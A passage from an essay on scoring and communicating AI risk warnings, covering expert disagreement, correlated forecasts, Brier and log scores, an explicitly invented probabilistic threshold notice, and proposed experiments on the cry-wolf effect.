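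Disagreement between experts is a bigger problem than imprecision. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Earlier research cited by Dries and colleagues found that reporting a dispute among scientists can make a source less credible, while giving a numerical range doesn't. Reporting a panel's median forecast doesn't solve this, because it hides the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

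The *P(doom)* survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study them, so a listener can't use this finding to decide whom to believe.

Disagreement between forecasters is useful when the event can be checked soon. Suppose one forecaster gives a capability a 90% chance of arriving within a year and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the odds shift by a factor of nine towards the second forecaster. If they had said 55% and 45%, the same outcome would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.2. A warning service could therefore keep separate records for forecasters who disagree and compare them as results come in. This works badly for extinction, since forecasts of 99% and 0% are both compatible with everyone still being alive.

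The remaining objection is that many AI warnings share an assumption, usually that capability will keep growing at its recent pace. Epoch AI notes that scores on its benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of ability. Suppose a source issues ten warnings, each with a 20% chance, and all ten depend on a 40% chance that growth continues. If growth continues, each event has a 50% chance of happening, and if growth stalls, none of them happens.

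Each warning is perfectly calibrated, but all ten fail together 60% of the time. Ten failures should therefore shift the odds against the source by a factor of only 1.7, compared with nine if the warnings were independent. A public that counted them as ten separate failures would lose far more trust than it should.

Probabilities alone can't fix this, because ten warnings of "20%" look the same in both cases. The source would have to say at the outset that the ten warnings depend on one assumption, and how likely that assumption is to hold. If growth continues and five of the ten events happen, the source would also have to count that as mostly one success. Likewise, the forecasters who underestimated one benchmark after another may have made a single mistake about the pace of progress.

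### A threshold notice that could be scored

OpenAI's notice of 7 August 2026 said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Here is an invented version with a probability, a date, a rule for settling it, and advice:

> We think there is a 40% chance that Astra meets our Critical threshold (plausible range 25% to 60%). An outside laboratory will test it by 1 September 2026 with its safety filters off. We will count the threshold as met if Astra, without human help, finds unknown flaws in at least three of five well-protected systems and turns them into working attacks. The laboratory will choose the five in advance. If it has not finished by that date, we will say so and publish a new probability. Until then we will keep Astra on isolated computers, unless our estimate falls below 5%. We advise operators of essential services to install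 security updates within two days.

Each part deals with a weakness in the real notices. OpenAI's policy refers to many well-defended systems without giving a number, so the rule supplies one. Using an outside laboratory keeps the company from grading its own warning. The test would also still apply if OpenAI later dropped the category, as it did with persuasion. The 5% limit explains in advance why the company takes precautions that will probably turn out to be unnecessary. If the tests found nothing, critics could still call the warning a false alarm, but they would have to explain why a 40% risk didn't justify isolating the model.

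The Brier score, the squared error that would score Jack Clark's forecast, works here too. The logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, punishes confident mistakes more heavily. Lower scores are better on both.

| Stated chance | Brier score if met | Brier score if not met | Log score if met | Log score if not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
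| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

If outside testers had agreed with OpenAI that Astra met the threshold, the 40% forecast would have scored 0.36. If OpenAI had raised the forecast to 60% on 18 August, when its wording grew stronger, the average score over the 25 days would have been 0.25. A statement like "cannot rule out" can't be scored, and companies may prefer it for that reason.

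It takes a series of scores to judge whether a company's probabilities are accurate, but the series need not be long. If a company stated a 40% probability in each of ten independent notices and only one came true, that result would be about ten times as likely if the true rate were 10% as if it were 40%. One company might take several years to issue ten notices, so an outside body should also pool notices across companies.

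That body should score rare and common events separately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions at a 5% base rate and 50 at even odds. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the even-odds questions has an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than guessing on the even-odds questions, gets a better score of about 0.10. A combined scoreboard could therefore rank the person best at foreseeing disasters below someone who is good at predicting ordinary benchmark results.

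### A randomised test of AI warnings

A laboratory experiment could test directly whether stated probabilities protect against the cry-wolf effect. Each participant would run an imaginary hospital's computer network for 40 rounds, and in 30 of them a fictional institute would warn that the next AI model might be able to break in. Protecting the network would cost 1 cent and a break-in would cost 10 cents, so the cost-loss ratio would be 10%. After each round, participants would learn whether the model could have broken in, even if they had paid for protection.

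Researchers would randomly assign people to receive a plain alert, a probability, or a probability with advice. They would also assign each person to a source with either 9 or 21 false alarms in 30 warnings, keeping misses equal between the two sources. The probabilities would have to be calibrated, averaging 70% for the more accurate source and 30% for the other. Protection would be worth buying at either probability, so it would be a mistake to stop buying it. The test would also show whether people treat 30% as too low to bother with, as many of LeClerc's students did.

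Participants should rate the institute's competence and motives before the first warning and after every fifth one. Comparing the first ratings with later ones would separate a protective effect from higher trust overall. Researchers should also ask participants beforehand how dangerous they think AI is, because people who doubt the danger and people who believe in it react differently when a source admits uncertainty. Half of the participants could receive the warnings from the company selling the model, to test whether stating a probability reduces or increases suspicion of the company's motives.

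The cry-wolf effect that Hembach-Stunden and colleagues measured was a fifth of a standard deviation, so even complete protection might have an effect no larger than that. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability would take about 780 people in each of the experiment's six groups. If the starting ratings predicted the later ones moderately well (a correlation of 0.6), about 500 per group would be enough, or 3,000 people in all.

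A second experiment could use real forecasts over 18 months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. An organiser could send the resulting warnings to subscribers and include the probability for a random half. The researchers could not control how many warnings came true, but both halves would see the same failures. Some subscribers who weren't sent the probabilities would read them elsewhere, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Others would lose trust and unsubscribe, so the researchers should count how many leave each group and pay them to answer the final survey.
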